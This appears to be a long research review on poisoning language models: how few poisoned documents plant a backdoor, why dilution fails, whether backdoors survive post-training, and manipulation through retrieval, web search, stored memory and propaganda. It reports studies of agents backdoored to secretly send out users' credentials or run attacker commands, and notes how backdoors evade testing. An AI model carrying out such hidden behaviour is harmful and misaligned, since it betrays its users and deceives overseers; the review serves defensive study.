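Fine-tuning sets are small enough for researchers to vary the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately over a wide range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

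They repeated the German backdoor on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with data sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. From these runs they derived a formula for the attack success rate, where n is the size of the data set and k the poison count:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

As k grows, 0.9^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. A larger n lowers the success rate, so more data does dilute the poison, but very weakly. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes only about 17% more poison in a data set of 100,000 examples than in one of 1,000. If success depended on the poisoned share of the data, it would take a hundred times as much. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same points, and their fit for the pretraining runs on Pythia doesn't include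 n.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is nearly constant only when everything else stays the same, and it changes a great deal with the training settings. With 1,000 examples in total, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, to a sixteenth of its original value. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the number also changed with model size in tests on adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains on top of a finished model. In those tests, an attacker needed 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at most 15 in one with 7 billion.

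*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate behaviour in an agent that carries out software tasks by running commands. Once the date in its instructions reached 2026, the agent was meant to send the user's credentials to an outside address while doing the requested work, and not mention this in its reply. The attacker in this scenario trains and publishes the model, and so controls the training data, but the experiment still helps show how much poison such a behaviour requires.

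The researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, each time on 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of test cases with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that level, even though 750 made up 49% of the mixture with the fewest clean conversations. With about 1,000 or more, the attack usually worked. The researchers found no steady trend when they sorted the runs by the share of poisoned conversations instead.

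A high proportion of poisoned examples therefore did not make up for having too few of them. The sweep is weaker evidence about dilution than the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold rather than a hundredfold. Results near the threshold also depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same mixture and almost the same final loss had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

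The clean conversations helped the attacker. When models had at least as much clean data as poison, 31 of 36 installed backdoors appeared in no more than 2% of cases without the trigger. When poison outnumbered clean data, only 7 of 27 were that well hidden, and the other 20 leaked credentials on ordinary requests too often to escape notice for long. An attacker who wants a hidden backdoor needs clean examples to teach the model when to behave normally.

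### A theory of why weak signals are enough

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, looked for a mathematical reason why so little poison can have such an effect. They studied a model that sorts points into two classes and is simple enough to solve exactly. The attacker takes a share π of the points in one class, moves each a distance α in a chosen direction, and gives them the label of the other class. This displacement is the trigger, and α is its strength. In an image, a stronger trigger would be a more visible patch. They asked how strong the trigger has to be when the share of poison is small.

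The answer depends on whether the model can learn its own features, meaning the properties of the input on which it bases its decisions. If the features are fixed, the model can only tilt the boundary between the classes. The poisoned points tilt it towards the trigger by an amount proportional to π × α. A new input with the trigger then lies a distance α along that direction, so the total push across the boundary is proportional to

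π × α × α = π × α²

When π falls, α has to grow as π^(−1/2) to keep the push the same.

A model that learns its features can do better, because it can build a detector for the trigger itself. In this model the detector responds to the square of the distance along the trigger's direction. Training gives it a weight proportional to π × α², and an input with the trigger activates it by α², so the push becomes proportional to

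π × α² × α² = π × α⁴

When a model learns its features, the trigger's strength has to grow only as π^(−1/4) as the share of poison, π, falls. With 100 times less poison, the attacker needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, compared with ten times for a model with fixed features. In both cases, a small share of poison leaves accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged.

Seddik and Seddik tested these laws on simulated data that matched the statistics of three small image collections, and the results closely followed the predicted slopes. But they poisoned between 1% and 36% of one class, thousands of times the rates in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

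They present the theory as an explanation of the near-constant poison count in language models, but it explains that result only in part. Its laws depend on the poisoning rate, π. If the attacker keeps the same trigger and the clean data grows, π falls and the attack weakens, even in a model that learns its features. Between the 600-million and 13-billion-parameter models in the table above, the training data grew about 22-fold. Under the theory, an attacker with a fixed poison count would need a trigger about 2.2 times as strong to offset that growth. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and saw no weakening. The theory can't account for a fixed count because it assumes unlimited data, where only shares are defined. It does show that estimates based on fixed features greatly exaggerate how much protection dilution gives.

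### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data sometimes makes poison more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) names this effect after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In the main experiment, researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had shown that a model's habits can pass to a copy of the same model through apparently unrelated output. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A new copy trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained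 the name Michael, and never otherwise.

The longer training that comes with more data doesn't explain this. When the researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, none of the answers were in German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, still without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and vanished when all were.

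The effect also occurs without one model training another. Researchers fine-tuned a model on 600 obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, with the name Michael in every request, and it then answered Michael in a nineteenth-century manner at most 10% of the time. When they added 20,000 current bird names for other users, the figure rose to 72%. Similarly, a small network that reads handwritten digits misread those marked with a white patch 9.8% of the time after training on the poison alone, and 60.5% of the time when the researchers added 9,000 clean digits without the patch.

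Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression, a formula that divides the credit for an outcome among several possible causes. In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael always occur together, so either could explain the German habit. Training tends to make the smallest change that fits the data, and since the task makes up much more of each example than the name does, nearly all the credit goes to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the habit never appears in the answers. The clean lists contain the same task without the habit, so the name is the only remaining explanation.

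Their formula for the fraction of the habit that appears in ordinary conversation with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × C))

P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of clean ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists crediting the task and the name, respectively, with a much smaller than c. The quantity q measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples raises it to about 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at about 3% however many are added.

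The experiments mostly agree with the conditions in this formula. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in all nine settings, and replacing the clean number lists with general instructions also eliminated them. Qwen3-8B needed at least about 500 poisoned lists, even with 100,000 clean ones. The formula is incomplete in two ways. A second model, Gemma, could learn the habit from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. At very low poison rates, more clean data weakened the effect again, starting when batches averaged less than one poisoned example.

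That last condition matters for text from the web. In the largest of Souly and colleagues' runs, 250 documents amounted to about one per billion tokens, while a batch in their Pythia experiments held about two million tokens. Poison in a web collection is therefore much sparser than in the experiments where clean data helped. Clarke and colleagues worked with two fairly small language models and did not test pretraining. Their result is a more immediate concern for fine-tuning, where developers often combine many examples of the same task from different sources. It also means that a developer who tests one data set alone may wrongly judge it harmless.

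### Damage that does depend on the rate

Poison can also make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Their poison was much like that of Souly and colleagues, a trigger followed by random characters or by French, but they ignored the backdoor and looked at ordinary text. For every poisoned model they trained a clean one in the same way and compared the two models' perplexity. The relative increase roughly followed

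increase in perplexity = C × ε^a

where ε is the poison rate, and C and a are constants fitted to each set of runs. If an attacker's poison count stays fixed while the data set grows tenfold, ε falls to a tenth. The damage then falls tenfold if a is 1 and a hundredfold if a is 2. This is dilution of the kind that protects the mean of many thermometers.

The exponent began near 1 in both smaller and larger models, but during training it fell in the smaller ones, which makes dilution less effective, and rose in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both constants were higher in larger models. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than most backdoor research, and they warn that the same law may not hold at very low rates.

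Together with the backdoor experiments, these results suggest that creating a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents, while damaging a model's writing in general depends on their share of the training data. The 250 documents that gave a 13-billion-parameter model a backdoor were far too few to damage its writing in general. To make a commercial model write badly on every subject, an attacker would have to corrupt a noticeable share of its training data.

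Halder and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the difference. In their simplified model, each training example carries information about only one of many features. If every feature has many examples, the clean ones outweigh the poison, and each feature is off by a small amount. But if the number of features grows along with the data, each feature still has only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned example is enough to corrupt the feature it lands on. Lowering the poison rate reduces the number of corrupted features but does not repair the ones that remain.

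Dilution helps less when features have few examples. In one version of the model, diluting the poison 100-fold makes the damage 100 times smaller if every feature has plenty of examples, but only ten times smaller if each has few. Language probably has both kinds of feature. Common grammar occurs in nearly every document, while the name of a small firm may occur in four. Collecting more text adds examples of grammar, but it also brings in new names that are just as rare.

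### Beyond 13 billion parameters

The evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining stays constant comes from models far smaller than the best commercial ones. Llama 3 70B, already an old model, learned from about 58 times as many tokens as the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. If 250 poisoned documents were still enough to compromise Llama 3 70B, there would be only one for every 60 billion tokens. Nothing in the results so far suggests a point at which the attack would begin to fail, but extrapolating that far is uncertain.

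Souly and colleagues also did not test models trained on very large amounts of data for their size. They used at most 40 tokens per parameter, and only 20 for their two larger sizes, while Llama 3 70B had more than 200. Training a model on more text adds clean data without the faster learning that a larger model would bring. If the constant count depends partly on those two effects cancelling out, dilution would be most likely to reappear in models trained this way.

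Experiments on larger models have mostly used fine-tuning. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in roughly 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to test detection methods. They report high attack success rates, but they fixed the poison rate at 1%, 5% or 10%, and most of their models had 10%. This shows that a large share of poison works in large models, but leaves open whether a small fixed number of poisoned examples would.

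The planted behaviours are also simple. Producing gibberish or switching to German takes a single, drastic change in what the model writes, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may require more data. The agent that leaked credentials needed at least 750 examples, compared with 50 to 90 for the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Those two experiments differ in the model and training settings as well as the behaviour, so they don't show how much of the increase is due to complexity. But a behaviour that needs ten times as much poison could still need the same amount however much clean data there is. The premise would fail only if the poison needed grew with the amount of clean data, and no experiment described here found it growing at anything like the same pace.

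### Which harms dilution prevents

Clean data protects against poison when it covers the same thing and contradicts it. A large data set is therefore a good defence against attempts to lower a model's general quality, change how it uses common words, or shift an average that many uncompromised sensors also measure. These attacks require control of a proportion of the data, so the work grows with the size of the data set.

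A larger data set is a poor defence against a backdoor with an invented trigger, or against a falsehood about a person or firm that few others mention. Honest text on other subjects doesn't correct either, and clean examples of the same task can even help tie a backdoor to its trigger. For narrow attacks like these, the third premise holds at every scale tested so far. False claims about famous companies are an intermediate case. There is plenty of honest text about the company, but perhaps little that answers the particular question, and in the small models of Graf and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples predicted the shift better than their share of the data did.

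It is harder to tell whether more data dilutes dishonest feedback votes. An attacker would have an advantage on an obscure subject, where a few hundred votes for one falsehood would face few honest votes. Yet Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of training on human preferences in which a backdoor meant to make the model comply with any harmful request failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. Most attackers could not supply 5% of the votes at a company that collects millions. However, that threshold is a share of the data, and only an experiment that varied the number of honest votes could show whether the attack's success depended on the share or the number of poisoned votes.

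## Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Most experiments on how many poisoned examples an attack needs tested models soon after they had learned from the poison, but the public uses models that have since gone through post-training. The argument from volume therefore depends on its fourth premise, that the poison's effect lasts into the deployed system. If post-training reliably removed planted behaviour, it would matter much less that 250 documents can create a backdoor in pretraining.

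### Why post-training might miss a backdoor

Post-training adjusts the same parameters that pretraining set, so new examples can overwrite earlier behaviour. Suppose a model comes out of pretraining with a planted tendency to praise one aircraft maker. Each balanced answer about companies in the fine-tuning data then moves the parameters away from that tendency.

Later training has less to correct when the planted behaviour is a backdoor. Suppose a model writes gibberish after a certain string and ordinary text otherwise, and the string appears in none of the developer's training examples. On those examples the model behaves like an unpoisoned model and has the same loss. Training changes parameters only to reduce that loss, which doesn't depend on what the model writes after the string. The backdoor may still weaken as a side effect, because the parameters that produce it also serve other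 purposes and change for other reasons.

The same holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. If the trigger never occurs in the tasks, the model never performs the planted action during training, so the action never receives a low score that would make it less likely.

Safety training, by contrast, conflicts with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because it includes thousands of examples in which the model should refuse them. Although none of those examples contains the trigger, training on them may also make the model refuse harmful requests that do.

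### Four behaviours planted in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to follow poison from pretraining through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe replies and trained them on preferences between pairs of replies. All the post-training data was clean. Each poisoned model had one of four planted behaviours:

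| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Lasted, in up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Lasted, and was stronger in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe replies |
| Preferring one product, or one false answer, over another | No | Lasted, as a consistent shift towards the planted answer |

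"Lasted" means a measurable difference from models without poison, which is a low bar for the preferences and a high one for the gibberish. Without the trigger, the models poisoned to produce gibberish wrote as normally as clean ones. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates, and it clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or about a million poisoned tokens.

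The failure of the third attack is hard to interpret. Safety training may have overwritten the backdoor, but the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, so the poisoning still had some effect. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which received only about 5% of a full training run, were too weak to learn to answer a harmful request coherently. They contrast their result with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning and found that safety training did not remove them.

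### Training against the planted behaviour

Two later experiments support the view that post-training suppresses a backdoor when the training directly opposes the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues took models with the backdoor that switches from English to German and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers, all without the trigger. In Pythia, which had learned the backdoor in continued pretraining, 2,000 examples cut the attack success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had learned it in fine-tuning, about 100 examples cut the rate to below 30%.

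In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when given a trigger phrase. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for the trigger to succeed more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training on safety data, with either of two common methods, then reduced the success rate to near zero in every model.

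Sanderson and colleagues say that clean safety training deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence comes from runs in which they also poisoned the reward model's data. This had little effect alone, but it restored the behaviour in a model that had already learned the backdoor during fine-tuning. A backdoor that almost never works in tests after clean safety training could therefore still be revived at a later stage.

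Developers can train against a behaviour only if they know what to look for. They all want models to refuse harmful requests, so ordinary safety training already opposes backdoors that make a model comply. But they have no routine reason to train a model to answer German questions in English. Souly and colleagues chose examples of this because they knew what the backdoor did.

### How slowly clean training wears a backdoor down

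More training on ordinary text also weakens a backdoor, even when nothing in the text contradicts it. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 batches, and the attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier batches, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to show a pattern.

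In another run, they trained a nearly finished Pythia model on five batches of poison, then on clean text for the rest of the original schedule, nearly 1,000 batches. The attack's success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. If it fell by ten points between the 10th and the 100th clean batch, for example, it would take until about the 1,000th to fall by another ten.

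Training on clean text also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, some strings that merely resembled the trigger set it off. They soon stopped doing so during clean training, while much of the response to the real trigger remained. A tester who tried similar strings would then be less likely to find the backdoor.

Clean data weakens a backdoor much more when it follows the poisoned data than when the two are mixed. Mixing in up to 100,000 clean examples barely weakened the backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B. But when Souly and colleagues trained the model on all the poisoned examples first and then on about 100,000 clean ones, the attack success rate dropped almost to zero. In the mixed set, new poisoned examples kept reinforcing the backdoor.

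Pretraining data from the web resembles the mixed set. If 250 poisoned documents land at random positions, on average about 0.4% of the data comes after the last one, which is about a billion clean tokens in a run of 260 billion. Any weakening of the planted behaviour must therefore come mostly from post-training, which usually involves far less text than pretraining.

### Preferences for well-known companies

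To see whether planted preferences last, Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean chat and safety examples. At the highest of their three poison rates, 0.1%, the preferences changed as follows:

| Model size (parameters) | Shift before fine-tuning (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
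| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The larger models took up the preference about as strongly as the smaller ones but lost much more of it in fine-tuning. At the largest size, 1.3 billion parameters, a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference to how much of the preference remained. After fine-tuning, these models had shifted by 2.3 points at a poison rate of 0.001%, 3.3 at 0.01% and 2.6 at 0.1%. The test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so chance could account for differences this small.

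Most of these figures come from poisoned text written as a labelled chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Real comments usually have no such labels, and when the poisoned text had none either, the two largest models retained essentially none of the planted behaviour.

Fine-tuning was the only later stage in these experiments, so preference training or reinforcement learning could have reduced the shift further. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived both fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues took their three pairs of companies from that work, but the two teams used different fine-tuning data and trained their larger models on different amounts of text relative to model size. Nobody has isolated which difference matters. The trend in the table may also not continue in larger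 models.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied a broader tendency, with no attacker involved. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added documents to some models' training data that showed AI systems behaving well or badly in difficult situations. These documents made up about 1% of the total. When asked to choose between a good and a bad action in similar scenarios, the model without the extra documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples and 51% for the model given bad ones.

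All the models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on the bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on detailed examples of bad behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to correct. They also found that other ways of adding such documents to pretraining caused a lasting increase in bad choices. Whether a broad tendency persists seems to depend on whether post-training reinforces or opposes it.

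### Commands run by an agent

A planted preference changes what a chatbot writes, but a backdoor in an agent can make it act on someone's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether poisoning only the pretraining data could lead a finished agent to download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poison rate of 0.1%.

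They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that works by typing commands. The models learned from about 144,000 examples of command-line work, general conversation and safe replies, then from about 9,400 safety preferences. Finally, the models practised on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check, using reinforcement learning.

The researchers tried two triggers. One was text that would occur naturally on the target's own computers, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to put in front of the agent. For each test prompt they drew 32 responses and recorded how often at least one contained the planted command, as well as the success rate for a single response. After all three stages of post-training, the averages over three training runs were:

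| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, at least one of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single response | Rare trigger, at least one of 32 | Rare trigger, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the largest model, the later stages barely affected the ordinary-trigger backdoor. The rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Without the trigger, the planted command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. Hu and colleagues had an AI model check a sample of the planted commands for the ordinary trigger, and it judged that 98.5% would have worked as written.

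The backdoor appeared to grow during fine-tuning, from 30.2% to 92.0% in the largest model. But the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so the 30.2% figure is a poor measure of the backdoor before fine-tuning. The results therefore can't show how much of the backdoor was removed by fine-tuning.

The table's results for the two triggers are hard to compare directly because the tests used different kinds of requests. The ordinary trigger was tested with requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a fairly natural response. The rare trigger was tested with unrelated jobs, such as searching files. This difference may explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The rare-trigger successes also clustered on a few prompts. If every response had an independent 1.8% chance of containing the command, 32 responses would include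 at least one success about 44% of the time.

The poison rate of 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents. If an attacker had to plant each one as a comment on a web page, they would need to post about 13 million comments, based on the inclusion probability estimated by Graf and colleagues. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 responses for only 1.4% of prompts. Five runs with 250 documents, on various model sizes and triggers, produced no successes after post-training. The results also depended on how the poisoned documents were written. Another kind, at the full 0.1% rate, reached only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and zero with the rare one.

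Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how much a backdoor weakens during fine-tuning, which Hu and colleagues could not do. In their scenario, a developer builds a coding agent from a model that its supplier has already fine-tuned to contain a backdoor. Before the developer's fine-tuning, the backdoor sent out the user's credentials in every test case with the trigger. After the developer fine-tuned the model on clean coding work, the attack success rate was 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

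Clean fine-tuning thus removed most of this backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest intact, as expected if the trigger never came up in the practice tasks. Zhan and colleagues also report that a supplier who prepares the model with this later training in mind can keep the rate at 76% in the 7-billion-parameter model. This requires control of the model, which someone who only posts text on the web doesn't have.

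### Larger models and longer post-training

The evidence for the fourth premise is strongest for triggered behaviours that ordinary post-training isn't designed to counter, such as writing gibberish or running a particular command. It is weaker for broad preferences, because any user can ask about them and any relevant fine-tuning example can change them. The experiments on poisoned data mostly go against the premise for compliance with harmful requests, although safety training may only hide the backdoor rather than remove it.

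Model size had opposite effects in the two main experiments of 2026. Larger models retained less of a planted preference in one but showed more of the agent backdoor in the other. This may be because larger models learn more from every kind of example, including fine-tuning examples that correct a preference and poisoned documents that later training doesn't contradict. Neither trend covers models above 4 billion parameters, so any prediction about frontier models, the most capable ones available, is a guess.

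No public study has poisoned a frontier model's pretraining data and followed the poison through that model's full post-training. Zhang and colleagues' largest model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 14 tokens per parameter, fewer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Hu and colleagues used 200 tasks for reinforcement learning, while commercial developers train agents on far more. They also did not test whether backdoors survive the stage of selected, higher-quality text that many developers add at the end of pretraining. Their planted command was a fixed string, so it is unclear whether a subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code suited to each project, would last as well.

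No one has reported whether the backdoors that 250 documents planted in Souly and colleagues' largest models would survive realistic post-training. The failure of 250 documents to produce a lasting backdoor in an agent doesn't settle this, because the agent had to learn to run a specific command, which is harder than learning to write gibberish. Developers could find out by planting harmless backdoors in their own real training runs, at several poison rates, and checking which ones still work at the end, as Zhang and colleagues proposed.

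## Manipulating what AI systems read while in use, and who is known to try

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so a false page can change an answer as soon as a search engine lists it. Input manipulation like this avoids the steps needed to poison pretraining data, where an attacker has to get the data past filters, wait for a developer to train a new model, and hope that the effect survives post-training.

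Removing a document helps distinguish input manipulation from data poisoning. The effect disappears if the model was only reading the document while in use, but remains if the model learned it in training. The test works only if someone removes every copy the system could read, including copies on other sites. The same page can also do both, first by manipulating the system's input when a search retrieves it and later by poisoning a training set that includes it.

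Researchers often use "poisoning" both for tampering with training data and for tampering with what a system reads while in use. Those who study document collections call planting documents in them "corpus poisoning", and writers on propaganda use "LLM grooming" for planting text in either training data or search results. This loose usage has confused the debate about Russian propaganda in particular.

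### How a system chooses what to read

A company that wants a chatbot to answer from its own manuals usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works in four steps:

1. Software splits the documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a user asks a question, the software turns it into numbers in the same way, and a program called a retriever fetches the passages whose numbers are closest.
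3. In some systems, a second program, the reranker, compares these candidates with the question more carefully and keeps the best few.
4. The language model receives the question and the remaining passages as a single text and writes an answer.

A chatbot with web search does something similar on a larger scale. It writes its own search queries, reads some of the pages a search engine returns, and may search again before answering.

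A planted document therefore works only if the retriever fetches it and the model then bases its answer on it, as *ShieldRAG* (2026) explains. Retrieval depends on how closely the document matches the question, whether or not it is true. The model may still reject a retrieved document, for instance because other passages contradict it. Some attackers plant instructions instead of false facts, a technique known as prompt injection. This can work because the model receives documents and genuine instructions as the same kind of text.

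### Questions that few pages answer

Suppose m planted pages and n honest pages match a question equally well, and the system reads a few of them at random. On average, the planted share of what it reads is

m / (m + n)

Three planted pages make up 60% of what an AI system reads on a subject if it also reads two honest pages, but 0.15% if it reads 2,000 honest ones. The billions of pages on other subjects don't change this share, so they offer no protection.

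*ImportSnare* (2025) reports a test attack that planted false pages in a documentation library consulted by a coding assistant, to steer it from matplotlib, a popular charting package, to a look-alike. The attack's success rate began to rise once planted pages exceeded 3% of the pages that mentioned matplotlib, or 0.01% of the whole library. If the library doubled in size by adding pages about other software, the attacker would need the same number of planted pages, which would make up half as large a share of the library.

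A data void is a topic with little or no reliable coverage. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids by inventing harmless false claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and checking that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about them. They then published a single page for each claim and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about it in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

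The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers. Only about a quarter of those answers included a warning. Phrasing the question sceptically helped only slightly.

Almost all the successes came from 41 of the 56 pages, which were either on an established site or on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google for indexing. The success rate for those 41 was 42.3%, which is enough to account for the whole 31% across all 56. The other 15 pages, on new sites that nobody had submitted, must have almost never appeared. To work, a page therefore has to be listed by a search engine as well as put online.

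One of the false claims concerned the Epstein files, a heavily covered story, and the attacker's page about it appeared in only 11.1% of answers. Legitimate coverage may have kept the page out of answers, but this was a single claim. Guerra and colleagues also assumed that users had already heard each claim and would ask about it in the attacker's terms. A parent who asks whether an invented supplement is safe may get the attacker's page, while one who asks which supplements are safe for children will probably get legitimate pages. The attacker therefore has to make the supplement's name known as well as write the page.

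As the web grows, popular subjects gain honest pages that make this kind of attack harder, but new names, places and events also appear that hardly anyone has written about. Breaking news creates a temporary void, since people start searching before reporters have established the facts. Web search has also made chatbots more willing to answer such questions. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the monitoring company NewsGuard found that chatbots now answered all its test prompts and had become more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news.

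### Planted documents in collections of millions

Laboratory tests use fixed collections, so researchers can count the planted documents exactly. *CamoDocs* (2026) describes an attack on HotpotQA, a research collection of 5,233,329 documents. The attacker planted ten documents for each of 100 questions, or 0.019% of the collection in total. For any one question, that is about two planted documents per million. Planting more can expose the attack, because documents written for the same question resemble one another and a filter can detect the cluster.

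*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports another test on HotpotQA data, in which the attacker planted five documents. The retriever fetched 100 candidates, and a reranker cut them to the five that the model read. The attack still succeeded 72.8% of the time. It succeeded more often when the retriever fetched only 40 candidates, since a longer list contains more genuine documents competing with the planted ones. The model was a small one, Llama 3 8B, and the planted documents could make up all five that it read.

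The attack in *SilentRetrieval* (2026) planted one document for each of 3,452 questions from Natural Questions, whose full collection has 2,681,468 documents according to *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025). As the collection grew, the retriever found the planted documents less often, and the attack success rate fell overall. More documents therefore weaken this kind of attack, at least when some of them compete for the same questions.

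Human inspection is an unreliable safeguard. Ten annotators with research experience flagged 14.7% of the *SilentRetrieval* documents as suspicious, compared with 56.7% of documents made by an earlier method, PoisonedRAG. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) describes a version of PoisonedRAG that plants five documents per question.

These experiments favour the attacker, who knows which questions users will ask and can write straight into the collection. On the open web, people phrase questions in many ways, and a search engine may never list the attacker's page. The results apply more directly to a company's internal collection if outsiders or many employees can add documents to it.

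### Stored memory

Many assistants save notes, such as a user's preferred writing style or current projects, and read them before answering in later conversations. An attacker who gets a false note saved can influence those answers. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that a planted fact may be "recalled and acted on weeks later".

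The removal test puts stored memory between input manipulation and data poisoning. The effect continues if the original web page or email is deleted, because the assistant has already copied its content, but ends if the saved note is deleted, because the model's parameters never changed. The attack lasts like data poisoning but is as easy to undo as input manipulation, if the user knows to look for the note. Most assistants let users view and delete their saved memories, according to Microsoft (2026).

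### Propaganda

The Pravda network republishes Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material on well over 100 websites. It published at least 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people read them. Daly's *Researchers Reveal How Russia's Propaganda Network "Infects" Leading AI Chatbots* cites NewsGuard figures showing that the main English site averaged 955 visitors a month. The small audiences led researchers to suspect that the sites exist to influence AI systems. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His speech is evidence of his own aim, but it doesn't prove that the network's operators shared it.

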